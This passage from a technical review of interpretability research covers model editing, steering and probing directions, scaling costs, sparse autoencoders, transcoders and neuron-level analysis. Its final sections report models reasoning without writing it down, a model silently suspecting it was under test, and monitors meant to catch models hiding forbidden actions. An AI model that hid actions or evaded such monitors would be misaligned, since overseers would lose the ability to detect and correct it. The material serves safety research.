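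ROME succeeds almost everywhere in GPT-J, with an average score above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same problem that tracing poses.

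Their explanation is that the layers keep adding to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing shows where information passes in a normal run, which is not necessarily where an edit can determine the answer. The tracing results were still useful for choosing a token, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject. But trying the edit at several layers and comparing the results is a more sensible way to choose a layer.

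### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Many papers argue that if an edit at a site changes the behaviour as expected, the site must represent that behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this argument on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to choose the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding the average difference between true and false answers at those heads made the model's answers much more truthful and informative than doing the same at 16 random heads.

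The advantage disappeared when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The trained edit at the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning with no restriction on which heads could change, but trained edits at random heads often worked just as well. They then trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were equally effective on their own, though none of the five had scored well with a probe.

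This result covers one concept in one model, and a trained edit has more freedom than an interchange intervention, which can only insert values from real runs. But learned subspaces also depend on training, so a researcher who claims that a location is special should run the same training at other locations.

### Detecting a behaviour and steering it

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it does. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked whether the direction that detects a behaviour can also steer it. It could for one behaviour in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which normally wraps structured data in formatting marks. A single direction distinguished wrapped answers from plain ones, and steering with it removed the marks every time.

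On questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", a probe could perfectly separate invented places from real ones from layer 5 onwards. But adding the average difference between the two groups made the model refuse less often and invent more. A second detection direction, built from words that typically begin cautious or confident answers, reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. It was nearly perpendicular (about 83 degrees) to a direction built from words that begin refusals.

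The researchers then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. Only one of 55 real questions became a false alarm. However, the baseline was no steering, so the result doesn't show that the rotation helped. In a preliminary test on 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

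The angle between the two directions was a poor guide. Llama-3.2-1B has a similar angle, yet it refuses questions about invented places without any help. A better sign was whether the steering direction could also detect the behaviour, which it did almost perfectly for formatting but only moderately well for invented facts.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A good probe gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot within each group. Suppose the averages of two groups differ by 2 in one number and by 1 in another, with within-group variances of 4 and 0.25. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, giving weights of 0.5 and 4, so it relies mostly on the second number, while the mean difference, (2, 1), points mostly along the first.

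They tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

direction ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × mean difference

Here Σ describes the variation within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a large one gives the mean difference. The researchers adjusted the strength of each direction so that they all changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Otherwise a direction could perform better just by changing the model more.

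For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, a direction between the extremes steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matching texts.

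### Forecasting from a small trial

A small trial may be a better guide to control than a location or a probe. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, compared the two approaches on 3,000 questions about science, mathematics, common sense and other subjects. For each question, they learned directions in Qwen3-1.7B that should strengthen or weaken one answer relative to another. They applied each direction at a strength of 0.1, then tried to predict its effects at 0.25 and 0.5.

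They predicted whether the direction would move the intended answer, whether it would damage answers to related questions or general abilities, and whether its effect would be clean, meaning it moved the answer without either kind of damage. An effect counted only if it was larger than 95% of those from random directions.

The table gives the AUROC of the predictions for a subset of 500 questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The baseline uses the model's original answers and basic facts about the question and method. Static localization adds measurements such as how well the direction separates the two answers.

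| Outcome | Baseline | With static localization | With the small trial as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended answer moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Related answers suffer | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| General abilities suffer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Clean effect | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The trial improved predictions a lot, while static localization added almost nothing. Two other models showed the same pattern. Some of the trial's predictive value comes from simple extrapolation, because a direction that does a little damage at low strength tends to do more at high strength. For both kinds of damage, a single measurement from the trial predicted about as well as the full model. For intended and clean effects, combining several measurements worked better.

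In a test on 100 questions, Jing and colleagues used the forecasts to choose a strength for each direction or leave the model alone. Damage to related answers fell from 6.0% with one fixed strength to 1.8% when weakening an answer, and from 5.2% to 2.2% when strengthening one. The method took about 2.6 trials per direction instead of 26. Compared with doing nothing, the overall benefit was small for weakening answers and not statistically significant for strengthening them.

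All these results concern the relative probabilities of two listed answers. When the model wrote freely, steering could change the text but did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. The trials also predicted poorly whether a ROME edit would succeed, so a small trial is most useful when it uses the planned kind of intervention.

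## Finding sites in the largest models

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest open models now have trillions. Few researchers outside the big AI companies have the hardware to run models of that size.

### Which costs grow with the model

The table compares three models, assuming that each stored number takes two bytes.

| | GPT-2 small | Alpaca 7B | Llama-3-70B |
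|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 32 | 80 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Length of a residual-stream vector | 768 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Memory for the weights | 0.2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Memory to store the residual stream for 1,000 tokens | 18 MB | 262 MB | 1.3 GB |
| Numbers in a full DAS rotation | 589,824 | 16.8 million | 67.1 million |
| Numbers in DAS with 16 directions | 12,288 | 65,536 | 131,072 |

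Activation patching takes longer in larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, timed it on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. Patching one MLP block on a batch of 32 examples took about 0.09 seconds in GPT-2 XL, 0.41 seconds in Gemma-7B and 2.3 seconds in Llama-3-70B. At that speed, patching the 80 MLP blocks in Llama-3-70B one at a time would take about three minutes, and patching each attention head at a single token would take more than three hours. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, covered all the MLP blocks in 5.1 seconds.

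However, calculating gradients takes more memory than an ordinary forward pass, which can discard most activations once the next layer has used them. Gradients require keeping the intermediate values of every layer between the site and the output. Learned masks and DAS have the same requirement.

Mueller and colleagues left out three methods on the larger MIB models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Exact patching would have taken too long to run, as would "optimal ablations", which learn the replacement values by gradient descent. The learned mask would have needed too much memory.

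For DAS, the number of searches matters as much as the size of each. An Alpaca rotation contains 16.8 million numbers and applies to only one layer, one token position and one hypothesis. Wu and colleagues searched seven layers with three random starts each, so each hypothesis took 21 training runs per token position.

The size of a full rotation grows with the square of the vector's length. Llama-3.1-405B has vectors of 16,384 numbers, so one rotation would contain 268 million numbers. A separate rotation for each layer at each token of a 100-token prompt would add up to 3.4 trillion numbers, about eight times as many as the model has. Learning only 16 directions reduces each rotation to 262,144 numbers. This saves a lot of memory but less time, because every training step still has to run the model forwards and backwards.

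Larger models may also need more controls. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter network with random weights and found a subspace that shifted its predictions to "dog" and "give", two words unrelated to the task. They expect such accidental findings to be more likely in very large models. Repeating a search on an untrained copy of the model would reveal them but roughly double the computation.

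People write the hypotheses, and the amount of work this takes doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. But larger models can do more tasks, including some, such as reviewing a contract, for which nobody has a list of variables.

### Running interventions on a model you cannot host

Companies keep the weights of most leading commercial models secret. The public interfaces to these models return text, and sometimes probabilities, but don't let users read or overwrite activations. Open models allow both, but the larger ones don't fit on a single GPU. A 530-billion-parameter model, for example, needs about 1 TB of GPU memory just to load (Fiotto-Kaufman et al.).

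Researchers can use existing software to run the interventions. Wu and colleagues released their method through pyvene, a library from Stanford. NNsight is a similar library that also works with a shared remote service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). A remote experiment works as follows:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that specifies which activations to read or replace.
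2. NNsight converts the code into a graph of operations. It can check the graph for errors without running the model.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory and several users can share it.
4. NDIF runs the model, carries out the operations at the right points, and returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one demonstration, setting three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3-8B to a high value made the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie". Researchers can test code for this kind of intervention on a small local model, then run it on a large remote one by changing one setting. NDIF can also run several steps in one session, including training, so researchers don't have to download large activations between steps.

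NNsight, pyvene and a third library, baukit, took similar amounts of time on Llama-3-70B, the largest model in the published timings. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a library for its features rather than its speed.

NDIF makes large open models accessible, but outside researchers can't intervene in a closed model unless its owner installs a similar system. This is technically possible without releasing the weights, since NDIF users never need their own copy. For now, most interventions on the strongest models depend on the companies that built them.

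### Chinchilla in 2023

An early study of a large model came from inside such a company. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions. They needed a large model because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task. When choosing the letter of the right answer, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%.

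Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP block, which gives 5,200 components at the final token. The researchers narrowed these down without patching each one. The model's logits are a sum of what all the components write to the residual stream, apart from a final rescaling, so one run is enough to calculate every component's direct contribution to the right letter. They averaged these contributions over 128 prompts and found that just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution.

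They then patched the 45 components one at a time, using source prompts with a different correct answer. The total effects matched the direct contributions only loosely. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not fully explain. Head 18 in layer 24 had an unexpectedly large total effect because it passes information to later heads. Patching all 45 components together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

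The most interesting heads attend from the final token to the correct letter and copy it to the output. When the researchers compressed the information these heads use to find and copy the letter, three-dimensional subspaces were enough to preserve performance. Part of that information seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "the third item". But this only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the options were labelled with random letters instead of A, B, C and D.

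Lieberum and colleagues showed that standard methods could find influential components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. However, ranking components by their direct contributions favours those near the end of a circuit. The researchers offered only preliminary evidence about the earlier stages and did not study how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct.

### Training features for every layer

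Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers explore a model without a hypothesis, but someone has to train them first. Google DeepMind has trained them for two families of open models. The first collection, Gemma Scope, took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, and Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for it (Google DeepMind, 2024). Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For this collection, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters, far more than the Gemma models contain (Google DeepMind, 2025).

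Each layer has SAEs at three places: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reduced the compute needed for the chat versions of the models by starting from SAEs already trained on the base versions. They also trained a wider range of SAEs at four depths in each model. For finding features connected to a behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs at these depths, usually with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time.

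Public collections like these don't guarantee better sites, as the MIB comparison with ordinary neurons showed. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure SAE quality.

### How a replacement model turns features into sites

An SAE describes the activation at one location but doesn't show how the model computed it. A transcoder is a related network that imitates an MLP block's computation, predicting the block's output from its input using a small number of active features. Replacing every MLP block with a transcoder gives a replacement model whose steps are easier to follow than the original's.

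Researchers use the replacement model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another on a particular prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns.
2. Use the transcoders to list the active features at each token.
3. Keep the attention patterns fixed and calculate each feature's direct effect on later features and on the answer. With attention fixed, these effects are linear. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.4, it adds 0.8 to that feature's input.
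4. Remove the features that have little influence on the predicted token.

Each remaining feature is a candidate site. A researcher tests one in the original model by changing the MLP's output along that feature's direction, as when swapping an SAE feature.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the original may work differently. If the graph shows that feature A activates feature B, suppressing A in the original model should weaken B and change the answer accordingly.

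Anthropic tested its graphs this way in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published case studies come from that quarter.

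Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce also remains unexplained.

Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. On one prompt for Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on the answer.

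The disadvantage of cross-layer transcoders is the number of connections between layers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, which makes 351 combinations of a layer to read from and a layer to write to. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 1,953 combinations, and its vectors are also longer. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to keep the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

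### Going back to neurons

Using the model's own neurons, the hidden units in the middle of each MLP block, would avoid the need to train features. Several studies in late 2026 argue that it was a mistake to give up on neurons, as many researchers had done because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, presented this as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. It estimated that about 90% of the halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. The percentages depend on where the researcher draws the line between one job and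 two, and on how much weight they give weak activations.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested how many neurons a model needs at once, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

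*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, including six mixture-of-experts models. With the same limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needs roughly 287,000, about 20 times the smallest model's 14,000. Larger models therefore leave more neurons to examine, even though they need a smaller share of them. These figures cover everything the model needs to predict ordinary text, so a single variable may involve far fewer neurons.

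Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the swaps. If the router selects different experts in the base and source runs, a neuron that is active in one run may not be computed in the other. Changing the residual stream before the router can also change which experts run. To test one expert's neurons, a researcher may have to keep the router's selections fixed, much as others do with attention patterns.

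Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

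Even so, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a neuron that is easy to describe may not be a sufficient site by itself.

### Letting an agent choose the site

Nobody can read descriptions of hundreds of thousands of neurons for every experiment, so researchers have begun giving this work to AI agents. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write the descriptions, then tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would activate.

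In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a task. The selection used the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, automatic descriptions, and readings from the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe this lens as a way to read the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. It uses a single linear map for each layer, so applying it takes little compute once the maps are calculated.

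The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models.

These results are promising because the neurons themselves required no training or labels. But as with trained edits, successful steering doesn't show that a neuron normally controls a behaviour. An agent can also try many more candidates than a person, so testing on examples it has not seen matters even more.

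In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report, as a preliminary result, that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. If this holds up, researchers could discard many candidate sites before running an intervention.

### Long reasoning traces

Finding sites is also harder in models that write out their reasoning before answering. A trace of 10,000 tokens in Llama-3-70B produces 800,000 residual-stream vectors, which take about 13 GB to store. Two traces rarely have the same length or follow the same steps, so matching positions between them is much harder than between two short prompts.

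An early swap can also change the words the model writes next. If the researcher keeps the original text fixed after the swap, the experiment measures the effect on a trace the model might not have written after the swap. If the model continues freely, the experiment includes the effects of the new text, and the researcher may need many runs to separate those effects from random variation. MIB avoids these problems because its tasks have short answers.

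Reading a model's reasoning trace is much easier, but models can reason without writing everything down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

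### Anthropic's change of priorities

This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its focus. The team's main goal used to be to explain fully how a model works by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they interact. In the update, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months.

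The team wants to monitor models' internal activity and find the causes of particular incidents, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving more practical. One tool for this, the natural language autoencoder, revealed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, although the model had not said so, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier*. Anthropic already uses monitors built on this kind of tool but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main protection.

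Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems and measuring progress on them.

Both teams have models and hardware that most researchers lack, so their decisions are evidence that computing power alone has not made full accounts practical. The decisions are weaker evidence that such accounts are impossible, since the teams also changed direction because safety problems had become more urgent. Cammarata is more hopeful and thinks, based on the work on neurons, that researchers can study networks directly without first untangling them.

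Investigating an incident still requires causal tests. A text description of an activation might suggest that a model hid an action because it expected punishment, but this is only a hypothesis, like the output of a probe. A researcher can test it by replacing that activation with one from a run in which the model had no reason to expect punishment, then checking whether the model still hides the action. This takes far less work than explaining the whole model, although the researcher still has to find the right site.
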